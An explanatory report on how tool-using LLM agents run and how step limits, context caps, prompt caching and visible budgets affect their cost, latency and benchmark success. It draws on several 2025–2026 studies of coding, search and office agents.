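# Step limits and history caps in LLM agents: what they bound, what truncation loses, and how far action records can be trusted

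## How a tool-using agent runs, and where its run can be bounded

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. It cannot by itself look up an order, send an email or change a file. An LLM agent is a system that connects such a model to tools, which are software functions that do these things, and lets the model call them repeatedly until a task is complete. Coding assistants that edit and test programs work this way, and so do customer-service systems that read a company's database and act on it.

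The harness is the software around the model. It sends text to the model, executes the tools, enforces limits and controls how much of the run so far the model can read. The agent loop is the cycle of model response, tool execution and result. Nothing in the loop guarantees that it will end or that the accumulated text will stay short, so designers usually add bounds. A step limit bounds the number of cycles, and a context cap bounds how much of the run so far the model reads in each one.

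### One pass of the loop

In a hypothetical example, an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent's operator has written a system prompt, which is text that begins every request. It contains the shop's refund policy and describes the available tools, such as one for looking up orders and one for issuing refunds. An employee then sends a message asking the agent to work through a queue of complaints. The message includes the sentence "ask me before any refund above $100".

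The harness joins these texts into a prompt and sends it to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the next steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and they are much the same in other agents. Software on the provider's side converts the prompt into tokens, integers that stand for words or fragments of words. The model generates new tokens one after another, and the software turns them back into text. That text is either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request containing the name of a tool and its arguments, such as the order-lookup tool and an order number.

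At this point nothing has happened in the shop's database. *How tool use works*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the arrangement as a contract: the developer specifies which operations exist, the model outputs a request for one of them, and the developer's code carries it out. (Anthropic's own servers run a few tools, such as web search.) The harness reads the request, runs the lookup and receives the order record. It then sends the model a new request containing everything in the previous one, the model's response and the tool result. The model takes all of this as input and produces another response, perhaps a call to the refund tool, and the harness repeats the process.

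The loop normally ends when the model responds without calling a tool. A tool failure doesn't have to end the loop. In Strands, an open-source toolkit for building agents, the harness returns the error message to the model as the tool's result, so the model can try something else.

A turn, or step, is one model response plus the results of the tool calls it requested. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the guide to a kit for building agents on the company's Claude Code software, uses "turn" in nearly this sense. Bolin uses it for everything from a user's message to the agent's final reply, so a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. Anyone comparing turn limits across products has to check which meaning each product uses.

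Real harnesses vary a good deal around this pattern. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven, including Codex, are built mainly on ReAct, the plain cycle of thought, tool call and observation. Aider gives the model no tools; the user picks the files and the model writes the edits. Agentless runs a fixed sequence of ten scripts instead of an agent loop. Moatless Tools offers 37 kinds of action and explores alternative continuations as a search tree. The agents also use seven different strategies for handling long histories. Rombaut ran no benchmarks, so the survey doesn't show which designs perform better.

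### Why the model reads everything again

The second request in the refund example repeats all of the first because the model keeps nothing between requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes a service that is stateless by default, so the developer's program sends the full conversation every time. With OpenAI's equivalent, a request can optionally refer to an earlier response by its identifier. Bolin explains that Codex doesn't use this option, mainly to keep every request self-contained and to support customers who do not allow OpenAI to retain their data.

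The model therefore has no access to earlier text that the harness does not resend. The employee's sentence about $100 can guide the model at turn 30 only if request 30 contains that sentence or something that preserves its meaning. The same holds for facts, such as which customers have already received their money.

This dependence also means the history is whatever the harness supplies. Anthropic's interface accepts earlier "assistant" messages that a developer wrote by hand, and the model reads them like any others. However, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, returns an error if the harness edits an earlier message and then sends back a block of the model's reasoning from a later turn.

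Anthropic's message threads, in beta since 2 November 2026, are an apparent exception to statelessness. Anthropic's servers store the conversation, and the developer's program sends only what is new. This makes requests smaller, but the model still works from the text of the conversation. A thread expires five minutes after its last request.

The cost of all this repetition is easy to work out for the refund agent. Suppose that the system prompt, tool descriptions included, is 2,000 tokens long and the employee's message 200. Suppose also that every turn adds 2,000 tokens, of which the model writes 300 and the tools return 1,700. The first call to the model then reads 2,200 tokens, the second 4,200, and call number *k* reads 2,200 + 2,000(*k* − 1). Over *n* calls the input adds up to

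$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl[2{,}200+2{,}000(k-1)\bigr]=2{,}200\,n+1{,}000\,n(n-1)=1{,}000\,n^2+1{,}200\,n.$$

For 40 calls that is 1,600,000 + 48,000 = 1,648,000 tokens. The history at the end of the run is only about 82,000 tokens.

| Calls | Input tokens in the last call | Input tokens in the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,200 | 112,000 |
| 20 | 40,200 | 424,000 |
| 40 | 80,200 | 1,648,000 |
| 80 | 160,200 | 6,496,000 |

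Doubling the number of calls makes the model read almost four times as much text, because a longer run contains more text and the model rereads each piece in more later calls. In a run of 40 calls, the model rereads the order record from turn 1 in 39 later calls and the record from turn 39 in only one. Fan and colleagues (2025), whose measurements of coding agents Rombaut cites, named the growth of the prompt the "token snowball effect".

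### Prompt caching

Providers mitigate this with prompt caching, which stores the model's computation on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when a later request begins with exactly the same tokens. Caching works well with a history that only grows at the end, because each old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. Bolin writes that with cache hits, the computation needed to run the model over a conversation grows linearly with its length instead of quadratically.

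With caching, the customer's bill grows more slowly than the number of input tokens processed. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price for writing tokens to its five-minute cache and a tenth of the normal price for reading them back, or a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5. In the refund run, 80,200 input tokens are new and the other 1,567,800 are repeats. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens, so the input for 40 calls costs about $6.59 without caching and about $0.71 if every repeat comes from the cache. For 80 calls the cached figure is about $2.07, nearly three times as much for twice the calls, because the number of repeated tokens still grows quadratically, though each is billed at a twentieth of the normal price.

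Those figures also assume that no request misses the cache, but changing the list of tools mid-conversation is enough to cause a miss. An early version of Codex lost cache hits because it listed some tools in an inconsistent order. The Codex team now reports a change of working directory by appending a new message instead of editing the old one. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a cache's lifetime runs from the start of the last request that used the stored text, so if a refund agent waits ten minutes for the employee to answer a question about a $150 refund, its five-minute cache will have expired. A harness that removes old turns changes the prefix, so every method of shortening the history also causes misses.

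### Two bounds on one loop

A step limit caps the number of model calls in a run, while a context cap limits the input to each call. Each applies regardless of the other. With a step limit of 40 and a context cap of 20,000 tokens, the refund agent can make at most 40 calls, each with no more than 20,000 tokens of input.

Developers can set a step limit without a history cap, or a history cap without a step limit. Anthropic's kit has no limit on turns or spending unless the developer adds one, but it automatically summarises older history when the context window is nearly full. Mini-swe-agent, the deliberately minimal agent in Rombaut's survey, has a stop signal for exceeded limits, but it sends the model its entire raw history and crashes when that history no longer fits.

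A limit on total work can also be set in tokens, which makes it easy to confuse with a limit on prompt size. Strands lets a developer limit the cumulative tokens of one run, and its documentation uses 10,000 as an example. The refund agent would use 2,500 tokens of input and output in its first turn, 4,500 in its second and 6,500 in its third. Strands checks the total between turns, so it would stop the run after the third turn, at 13,500 tokens, with a history only 8,200 tokens long. Like a step limit or a spending limit, this token budget limits the run as a whole and does not directly limit the size of a single prompt.

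Step limits exist mainly to stop runaway loops. The loop normally ends when the model responds without a tool call, so a model that keeps repeating the same failed lookup with well-formed calls doesn't end it. Anthropic's guide warns of long runs on open-ended requests such as "improve this codebase", and recommends a budget as a default for agents in production. Long runs also often fail. Fan and colleagues found that failed attempts used up to four times the resources of successful ones.

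Context caps exist because a model's context window is fixed. The window is the largest number of tokens the model can handle in one request, counting both input and output. Windows have grown from 200,000 tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a million for Claude Fable 5.2, but a loop that only appends will eventually fill any of them. The refund agent could make 99 calls within the smaller window and 499 within the larger one before the next request failed to fit. An agent with neither a step limit nor a context cap will therefore still hit an error when its window is full. That limit does little to control spending, because by call 499 the agent would have read roughly 250 million input tokens, which would cost about $1,000 at the Opus 5.5 price without caching.

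Latency is a reason to limit both the history and the number of steps, because longer prompts take longer to process and every turn adds another wait. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was current, Anthropic reported a delay of 11.5 seconds before the first output token for a 100,000-token prompt, or 2.4 seconds if the prompt was already cached. Current models will have different timings, but an agent that makes 40 calls in sequence still waits for a first token 40 times.

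A step limit and a context cap bound different things and can cause different failures. A limit of 40 steps still allows the last prompt to reach 80,200 tokens. A cap of 20,000 tokens per prompt holds the same 40 calls to at most 800,000 input tokens and makes the total grow in proportion to the number of turns, but the loop can still run forever. A step limit can stop the refund agent halfway through its queue, after it has paid some customers but not others. A context cap can remove the employee's sentence about $100 from the prompt while the agent keeps running with access to the refund tool.

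## Step limits: what they count, how they stop a run, and what they cost in success

A harness can end a run after a set number of model turns, tool calls, tokens, dollars or seconds, or when the agent keeps repeating itself. People call most of these step limits. If the refund agent's model requests ten order lookups in a single response, a harness that supports parallel calls runs all ten before it calls the model again, which uses one turn but ten tool calls. If the model can also request several refunds at once, the agent can issue more than 40 refunds under a limit of 40 turns. An operator who wants to cap refunds at 40 has to count calls to the refund tool.

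### Turns, calls, dollars and seconds

A spending limit caps tokens weighted by their prices, so a run reaches it sooner when requests miss the cache. How much an agent can do within a time limit depends on how fast the provider and the tools respond. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) ran an agent called Hermes with several models under a limit of 300 seconds per task. The average task took 27 seconds with Claude Opus 4.6 and 258 seconds with Kimi K2.6, whose provider was slower to respond. A task that times out scores zero, so scores under such a limit partly depend on the provider's speed.

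When a run has two limits, usually only one of them has any effect. *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark in which models edit code over competitive rounds, allows 30 turns and $1 per round. Agents almost never reach the dollar limit, but some models often use all 30 turns. For coding agents, a turn limit is a reasonable substitute for a spending limit. In *TurnCost* (2026), the number of turns accounts for 84% of the variation in the logarithm of a run's cost.

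Researchers also disagree on what a turn is. *More with Less* (Gao and Peng, 2025) counts each interaction with the model as a turn. *EET* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which uses Gao and Peng's method as a baseline, describes a turn as a single tool invocation. The two counts match only if the model requests one tool at a time. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), a turn is a whole working session of up to 120 shell commands.

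There is no standard value for the limit. Xue and colleagues compared four agents that ran the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, and let each keep its own loop:

| Agent | Limit on the loop | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 50 iterations | 300 seconds |
| nanobot | 30 iterations | 300 seconds |
| ZeroClaw | recursion limit of 100 | 300 seconds |
| Agent-Zero | none listed | 1,200 seconds |

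The limits also use different units, and an iteration in Hermes may not be the same amount of work as a recursion step in ZeroClaw. Agent-Zero received four times as long because it delegates work to sub-agents, and with 300 seconds too many of its runs timed out before finishing a single task. OpenCode, a coding agent, has no built-in limit on steps or cost, so *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* imposes only a 2,400-second time limit on it. The study gives mini-SWE-agent the same time limit, plus limits of 120 commands and $5.

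Repetition detectors, unlike step limits, respond to what the agent does rather than how much it does. In *WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026), agents were given office tasks such as updating spreadsheets and sending messages. The harness ends a run as stuck after five identical actions in a row, and separately caps every run at 30 steps. Matching identical actions catches the refund agent that keeps repeating one failed lookup, but it would miss an agent that alternates between two failing lookups. Gao and Peng describe a coding agent that spent 82 turns rewriting a function, undoing its own edits and fixing errors it had introduced, and still submitted an incorrect fix. Matching would probably miss this failure too, because every edit was a little different. A cap on total steps is crude, but it ends a run even if the agent keeps varying its actions.

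### What the harness does at the limit

When a run reaches its step limit, the harness can raise an error and discard the unfinished work, or return a fixed message that the run stopped early. It can also make the model write a final answer from whatever it has found, submit the work in its current state, or pause so that a person or program can grant more steps.

Studies differ in how they score an agent that runs out of turns. In Gao and Peng's experiments, an agent that runs out before declaring the task complete generally leaves an empty patch (a set of code changes), which counts as a failure. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* instead scores whatever file the agent left at the required location. It also stops a session after three malformed responses in a row.

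A forced final answer is risky because it looks like an ordinary one. LangChain, an open-source toolkit for building agents, once documented this option with an example where every tool call failed but the final answer still sounded confident. A user who sees only that answer cannot tell that the search never succeeded, whereas an error or a fixed message shows that the run was cut short.

Forced answers can still be correct. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (Dragic, Rio and Ifrah, 2026) tested an agent that answers questions about a fictional bicycle factory by searching a network of linked concepts and data tables. When its budget of tool calls runs out, the agent has to answer with what it has. With a budget of 10 calls, it ran out on 118 of 258 questions and answered the other 140 voluntarily. Its accuracy was 63.6%, or about 164 correct answers. Even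 if all 140 voluntary answers were right, about 24 of the correct answers must have been forced.

None of these options undoes the agent's earlier actions, such as issuing refunds. A pause keeps the history, so a refund agent that stops after 23 of 40 complaints can continue from complaint 24. A new run with the employee's original message would start again from the first complaint.

### Success as a function of the limit

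The effect of a limit on success is easiest to work out for an agent that doesn't know about it. Such an agent behaves exactly as it would have done without a limit until the harness stops it. Let *T* be the step at which it would submit its work if nothing interrupted it, and let $W_k$ equal 1 if the work is correct after step *k* and 0 if it isn't. With a limit of *n* steps, the probability of success depends on what the harness does with unfinished work:

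$$S_{\text{discard}}(n)=P(T\le n \text{ and } W_T=1),\qquad S_{\text{submit}}(n)=P(W_{\min(T,n)}=1).$$

If the harness discards unfinished work at the limit, a run succeeds only if the agent submits a correct answer within *n* steps. If the harness submits that work instead, a run also succeeds when the agent is still working at step *n* but its work is already correct. Submitting unfinished work therefore raises the success rate by the proportion of such runs.

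In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, 70 finish within 40 steps, and 55 of those are correct. Another 12 would finish correctly later, so the agent would succeed 67 times without a limit. At step 40, 10 of the 30 unfinished runs hold correct work. Nine of these would also have ended correctly, but the agent would have gone on to break the other one. A 40-step limit therefore lowers the success rate by 12 percentage points, to 55%, if the harness discards unfinished work, and by 2 points, to 65%, if it submits that work.

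Raising the limit can never lower $S_{\text{discard}}$, because every run that finished correctly within the old limit also finishes within the new one. It can lower $S_{\text{submit}}$, since agents sometimes damage work that was already right. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, write the change from stopping early as

$$\Delta Q=-r\cdot u\cdot\delta,$$

where *r* is the share of runs that the rule stops, *u* is the share of those whose patch would have changed afterwards, and *δ* is the average net repair per changed patch, meaning later fixes minus later breakages. In the invented example *r* is 0.3. If the work would have changed in 20 of the 30 stopped runs, *u* is two thirds and *δ* is (3 − 1)/20 = 0.1, which gives the loss of 2 points. A developer can measure *r* and *u* from ordinary recorded runs, but *δ* requires knowing which patches were correct.

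If the agent doesn't know its step limit, researchers can test many limits on the same recorded runs. They can cut a run at step 40 and look up what the agent had at that point, because a hidden limit would not have changed anything before it. Yang and colleagues formally require that the rule not alter the agent or its environment before it stops the run, and that the recording preserve the actions, the states of the work and the costs. If the agent can see a countdown, the first requirement is not met and researchers need new runs.

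### What a 75th-percentile cap costs

Gao and Peng ran both kinds of test on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The benchmark checks whether a patch works by running tests that the agent cannot see. The models were Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 4.1, all now several generations old. Gao and Peng first ran each model without a turn limit. They then set limits at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each model's run lengths, which for Claude were 44, 52 and about 64 turns.

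In the new runs, the agent received a message after every tool result with the number of turns it had left. For comparison, Gao and Peng rescored the unlimited runs as if they had had an unannounced limit, counting every run over the limit as a failure. The table gives the share of tasks solved, first with the unannounced limit and then with the countdown.

| Model | No limit | 25th percentile | 50th percentile | 75th percentile |
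|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75% | 24% / 60% | 46% / 63% | 63% / 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 20% / 26% | 39% / 52% | 54% / 65% |
| GPT 4.1 | 62% | 24% / 49% | 40% / 57% | 54% / 57% |

An unannounced limit at the 75th percentile therefore lowers success by 12, 9 and 8 points. Long runs fail more often than others, but stopping them all also discards many that would have succeeded. Without the limit, Claude solved 12 of its 25 longest tasks (48%), compared with 63 of the other 75 (84%).

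Gao and Peng recommend the 75th percentile based on the results with the countdown, where costs fell by 24% for Claude, 38% for GPT 4.1 and 68% for Gemini. They report changes in solve rate relative to the baseline, so Claude's fall from 75% to 71% appears as 5.33%. Gemini's improvement from 63% to 65%, which they attribute to "a moderate sense of urgency", amounts to two tasks out of 100. Yang and colleagues estimate that detecting a two-point difference between independent runs takes about 1,200 tasks, so this result is weak evidence of a real improvement.

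The dollar figures also count every input token at full price. For Claude's unlimited runs, 186 million input tokens at $3 per million and 1.8 million output tokens at $15 per million come to about $585, which matches the reported $585.21 with no discount for cached tokens. An operator who gets cache hits would save fewer dollars than the study implies.

Retries also complicate the comparison between the two columns. The protocol allows up to three attempts when an agent produces no patch, but the recalculation from old runs cannot include retries. It is unclear how many retries took place. At the tightest limit, Gemini produced no patch on 63 tasks. Three attempts of 19 turns on each of those tasks would have used 3,591 turns, but the reported total for all 100 tasks is 1,749.

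Gao and Peng's other strategy starts with a low limit and extends it once if the agent runs out. When the limit started at the 50th percentile and could be extended to the 75th, the models solved 70%, 64% and 59% of the tasks, within two points of their results with a fixed limit at the 75th percentile, and cost 12% to 24% less. Unused turns cost nothing under a fixed limit either, so most of the saving must come from agents working faster when they are told the limit is lower.

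Later papers describe Gao and Peng's study in ways that are hard to reconcile without reading the original. Guo and colleagues use the extension from the 25th to the 50th percentile as their baseline. Yang and colleagues describe a cap that ends the run at the 75th percentile, and they omit the countdown. Both versions come from Gao and Peng's paper, but a 75th-percentile cap without a countdown corresponds to the recalculation, not to the strategy they recommend.

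Read that way, the two studies agree. Yang and colleagues applied the cap to five sets of recorded runs by Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, and found that it cut cost by 13% to 21% and success by 8 to 16 points. When they instead submitted whatever patch the agent had at the cap, the saving was the same and success fell by at most 4.3 points. Most of the loss therefore came from discarding patches that already worked. The exact size of these figures is uncertain because they use an older scoring method that missed some edits and understated certain models' results by up to 7 points.

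For a coding agent, submitting the current patch at the step limit looks like an easy improvement, since a reviewer can reject a bad patch. The case for submitting is weaker when the submission is irreversible. Submitting a half-finished payment file, for example, might not be better than submitting nothing, although processing half a queue of refunds may be better than processing none.

### Where extra steps stop helping

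Dragic and colleagues gave their agent, running on DeepSeek V4-Flash, budgets of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tool calls on two sets of questions about the factory. The agent was told its budget at the start and warned when it had used about 80%. Accuracy rose steeply up to 30 calls and then levelled off. Raising the budget from 10 to 30 calls cut the number of questions on which the agent ran out of calls from 62 to 3 in the set of 148, and from 118 to 11 in the set of 258.

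When the budget was large enough that few runs hit it, the agent averaged about 11 turns per question on the smaller set and 13 on the larger. Both averages are less than half of the 30 calls at which accuracy levelled off. A limit set at the average would have cut off a large share of the questions. The limit has to allow for the slow runs, and the average is a poor guide to how long those take.

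Repair loops show a similar curve on a smaller scale. In these loops, a program checks the model's output, for example by compiling it or running tests, and returns any errors so the model can try again. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Reichmann, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested four existing tools and a simple baseline with three inexpensive models, allowing up to ten repairs on tasks that included writing code, writing tests and translating programs. Most of the gain came in the first three or four repairs, and improvements dropped to near zero after the fifth to seventh.

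The benefit of further repairs varied more between tools than between models. One code-writing tool gained little after its first repair, while the baseline was still improving at the third. Models that started far apart tended to converge. With one tool, Qwen began at about 30% and Gemma at about 85%, and both levelled off at roughly the same point. Reichmann and colleagues did not repeat every configuration, so small differences between the curves may be noise.

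A limit of three or four repairs is not a sensible turn limit for an agent, because each repair is a complete new attempt followed by an external check, whereas an agent may use one turn to open a file. Gao and Peng report medians of 41 to 58 turns per task for five leading coding agents. With an external check, the program also decides when the work is good enough, which is difficult for an agent to decide itself.

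In theorem proving, too, the last gains take a lot of computation. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) reports results for a prover that runs for a fixed number of steps and writes proofs that the Lean proof checker can verify. It solved 41.8% of the problems with 22.3 million units of computation and 44.0% with 28.5 million, a gain of 2.2 percentage points for 28% more computation. An agent that decided where further attempts were worthwhile solved 43.6% with 20.4 million. A single limit for all problems uses too much computation on those the prover was never going to solve.

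### Finishing a task and knowing that it is finished

All of these curves mix an agent's ability to get the work right with its ability to stop. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by testing 20 models on 1,000 tasks in simulated houses, such as finding an object or turning on a lamp. At each step the model saw one picture from the agent's point of view. It got no confirmation that its actions had worked, and it had to end with a report on the state of the task. The step limit ranged from 5 to 40, depending on the task.

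Chen and colleagues scored the state of the house and the agent's report separately. Full success required both, so an agent failed if it ran out of steps before reporting, even if the house was in the required state. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached that state in 40.4% of the tasks and InternVL3.5-38B in 39.9%, but their full success rates were 37.1% and 17.4%. InternVL often completed a task and then kept acting until the steps ran out. In the simplest family of tasks, where the agent only has to click on a visible object, it reached the required state 79.2% of the time but had a full success rate of 16.0%.

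A higher step limit might not help such a model, because it may spend the extra steps in the same way. Chen and colleagues found that telling agents whether their actions had worked brought more tasks to the right state, but improved reports only for models whose reports already tracked the state of the house fairly well. This setting is harsher than most software work, where the agent receives the result of every tool call.

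Coding agents have a milder version of the problem. Yang and colleagues replayed about 6,000 runs by eight open models and scored the patches along the way. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-27B ran an average of 18 more commands after its own tests first passed, and these commands made up 42% of the cost of those runs. In 80% to 87% of those runs, it then submitted the patch it already had. In SWE-agent, a more elaborate harness, commands run after the tests first passed made up 66% of the cost.

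Yang and colleagues asked the model at the first passing test whether it wanted to submit now, but it agreed in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. When it continued, the patch was already correct 61% to 72% of the time. The model had some reason to be cautious, though, because the hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs in which the agent's own tests had passed.

This suggests stopping a run based on evidence about the work and keeping the fixed limit as a backstop. One of Yang and colleagues' rules ends the run when the agent's tests pass twice on the same patch. In 386 new runs with mini-SWE-agent, it saved 22.8% of the cost and lowered the success rate by 1.0 point, though the uncertainty was too large to rule out a loss of more than 2 points, the margin they had set in advance. In SWE-agent, the same rule lowered the success rate by 2.8 points, because that agent changed its patch after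 the stopping point in 40% of the stopped runs, compared with 10% in mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later edits broke more patches than they repaired, and stopping raised the success rate by 0.9 points.

The rule doesn't help models that rarely get a passing test, and it cannot identify a run that will never succeed. Yang and colleagues calculated that someone who knew the hidden test results could save 75% of Qwen's cost in mini-SWE-agent without losing any solutions. About half of that saving would come from abandoning the 30% of runs that never succeed. A fixed cap eventually stops those runs, which is probably the best argument for having one.

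Guo and colleagues try to recognise both cases by giving the agent summaries of similar problems it solved before. After it edits code or runs tests, the agent estimates its confidence and stops if it is high enough. When an agent produces several candidate patches, a very low score also ends the search. Across three coding agents and two models, the method reduced costs by 19% to 55%, and the success rate never fell by more than 0.2 points. The summaries also help the agent solve problems, so early stopping alone doesn't explain these results.

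### Benchmark scores depend on the limit

The same step limit affects some models far more than others. In *WORLDBENCH*, Ranaldi and colleagues capped runs at 30 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro hit the cap in 10% of the tasks, GPT-5 in 17% and EuroLLM-9B in 58%. The reference solutions need only two to five substantive actions, but on the tasks they solved, the weakest models used nearly 20 steps on average and Gemini about nine. Each task was run once and at one limit, so the results don't show how many of the unfinished runs would have succeeded with more steps.

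Raising the cap would probably help the slower models more, unless most of their unfinished runs were hopeless, so a ranking at 30 steps could change at 100. The treatment of unfinished work also matters, as Yang and colleagues showed with two versions of the same cap. A published score is hard to interpret without knowing both the cap and how unfinished work was treated, which is why Reichmann and colleagues ask researchers to report and justify their repair limits.

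The number of attempts is separate from the budget for each attempt, though the two are easy to confuse. On Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 problems in the run with a fixed budget and reportedly 5 across all attempts. The second figure also benefits from repeated tries, so the gap does not measure what a larger budget would achieve. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts, even if the limit on each attempt stays the same.

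## Limits the model can see: countdowns, pacing and finishing too early

A visible budget is a limit on steps, tokens or money that the model can read while it works. An enforced budget is a limit at which the harness ends or pauses the run. If the model can't see an enforced budget, the budget has no effect until the run reaches it. A visible budget can change what the model does long before then, for example by leading it to submit its work sooner.

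A limit can be visible to the model, enforced by the harness, both or neither. Gao and Peng's countdown was both, because the harness reported the remaining turns to the model and stopped the run when none were left. If the refund agent's operator writes "finish within 40 turns" in the system prompt but sets no limit in the harness, the limit is visible but not enforced. If the harness stops the agent at turn 40 without warning, the limit is enforced but not visible. An alert that emails the operator at turn 40 is neither, because the model never reads it and the run continues.

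### Showing an agent its tool budget

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested visible budgets mainly on agents that answer questions by searching the web. The agents had one tool for search queries and another for opening web pages, with a separate budget for each. A run ended when the agent gave an answer or exhausted either budget. The baseline agent never saw its budgets, while the other agent had a Budget Tracker that reported the calls used and remaining after every tool result.

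The tracker's prompt also recommended three to five varied queries at a time and up to three pages when at least 70% of the budget was left. Between 30% and 70%, it recommended fewer, more precise queries (two or three), and below 30%, one focused query and at most one page. Below 10%, the agent was to make another call only if essential.

The main tests used three benchmarks. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that take persistent searching to answer, BrowseComp-ZH has 289 about the Chinese-language web, and HLE-Search has 200 difficult exam questions that require a search. The table gives accuracy with 100 calls per tool, without and then with the tracker.

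| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6% / 14.6% | 31.5% / 32.9% | 20.5% / 21.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7% / 10.7% | 26.5% / 28.7% | 14.7% / 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% / 14.0% | 29.1% / 31.1% | 20.5% / 23.0% |

The gains are small, between 1.0 and 2.6 points, and each figure is an average of only three runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.4-point gain on BrowseComp-ZH is smaller than the 1.5-point uncertainty reported for its baseline score. Still, accuracy rose in all nine comparisons, which would be unlikely if the tracker had no effect.

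The tracker also raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp from 10.3% to 12.8% when the agent had only 10 calls per tool. The cost per question rose from 5.2 to 6.8 cents. Without the tracker, the agent needed a budget of 100 calls to reach 12.6%, which cost 9.9 cents per question.

Without the tracker, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.77 searches per question with a budget of 30 and 14.24 with a budget of 100. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a rigid strategy that ignores the available resources, but the agent couldn't see that its budget had changed. Raising a hidden limit can only affect runs that would have hit the lower one, and only 9% of the questions used all 30 searches. Gemini 2.5 Flash hit the limit of 30 on 43% of the questions, and its average rose from 22.8 to 29.9 searches when the limit was raised to 100.

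The largest gains came on SWE-bench Verified, where Gemini 3 Flash ran in mini-SWE-agent on all 500 tasks. With a limit of 50 tool calls, the tracker raised the share of tasks solved from 36.8% to 55.4%, although the average number of calls barely changed (from 46.0 to 45.7). An average of 46 out of 50 suggests that the limit cut off many baseline runs, so the tracker probably helped by getting the agent to submit a patch in time. Raising the hidden limit to 60 calls did almost as much, with 53.2% solved. With a limit of 70, the tracker raised the share from 63.0% to 70.0%.

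Finishing in time may not explain all of the gains. The same researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. With a limit of 10 calls, the tracker raised the average success rate from 47.8% to 55.5% and reduced the number of calls from 6.3 to 5.4. The baseline results were identical with limits of 30 and 50, so those limits evidently didn't affect the baseline. The tracker still raised the success rate by 2.4 and 4.2 points, respectively. The advice about how to spend the budget may have helped, or the difference may be noise. Every version of the tracker combined the count with the advice, so the experiments can't separate their effects.

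Liu and colleagues also built a more elaborate agent, BATS, which keeps a checklist of what it has tried and checks each proposed answer against every condition in the question. It then accepts the answer, continues, or switches to a different approach, depending on the result of that check and the remaining budget. After accepting an answer, it uses the rest of the budget for new attempts, and a model chooses among the results at the end.

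With Gemini 2.5 Pro, BATS scored 24.6% on BrowseComp, 12 points above the baseline. The tracker accounts for 2.0 of those points, the checklist and checking for 4.1, and the additional attempts for 5.9. BATS also made 87 searches per question instead of 14 and cost about $1.10 instead of $0.10. In a fairer comparison on a sample of 200 questions, BATS still outperformed an agent that made repeated independent attempts with a similar number of calls and gave the most common answer.

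### A reminder after every command

*CodeClash*, the coding tournament, uses a simpler reminder. After every command, the model sees the steps taken, the money spent and both limits. The prompt explains that at the limit the round starts with the code as it stands. It adds that running out of steps while writing notes or tests is fine, but that running out while editing the game logic could leave an invalid program. A player with an invalid program loses the round if the opponent's program works.

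All eight models received this reminder but used very different numbers of steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually took 23 of the 30 allowed, while GPT-5 and o3 typically stopped after about 15. Most rounds ended with a message from the model that it had made all the necessary changes. The number of steps varied little from round to round and didn't correlate with winning. No model played without the reminder, so the tournament doesn't measure its effect.

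### Anthropic's task budgets

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token budget that the model can see but that isn't enforced. The developer sets a total for the whole run, and Anthropic's servers insert a marker into the conversation showing how many tokens remain, which they update as the model works. The developer's program never receives this marker. As of June 2026, the feature was in beta for Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7, and it wasn't available in Claude Code.

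The count includes the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the results of those calls and its written answers. In the documentation's example, the budget is 100,000 tokens and the task is to check a codebase for security problems:

1. The model reasons about the task and requests a command that lists the project's dependencies. This takes 5,000 tokens, so the marker falls to about 95,000.
2. The harness sends back the full history together with a 2,800-token result. The server counts the result but not the repeated history. The model generates another 4,000 tokens, and the marker falls to about 88,200.
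3. The harness sends everything again with a second result of 1,200 tokens. The model writes a 6,000-token report and stops, leaving about 81,000.

The run has used 19,000 tokens of its budget. A task budget counts each token once, however many times the model processes it, so it is a poor measure of cost. The refund agent adds 2,000 tokens per turn, so 40 turns would use about 80,000 tokens of a task budget, while the model would process about 1.65 million input tokens. The cumulative limit in Strands counts a token every time the model processes it.

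The server can keep count only while the earlier turns are still in the request. If the harness replaces them with a summary, the server can no longer count the 19,000 tokens already used, and the marker would restart at 100,000. To prevent this, the harness has to send the remaining budget, 81,000, with the shortened history. Otherwise, an agent that compacts its history several times could exceed its budget several times over while the marker still showed plenty left.

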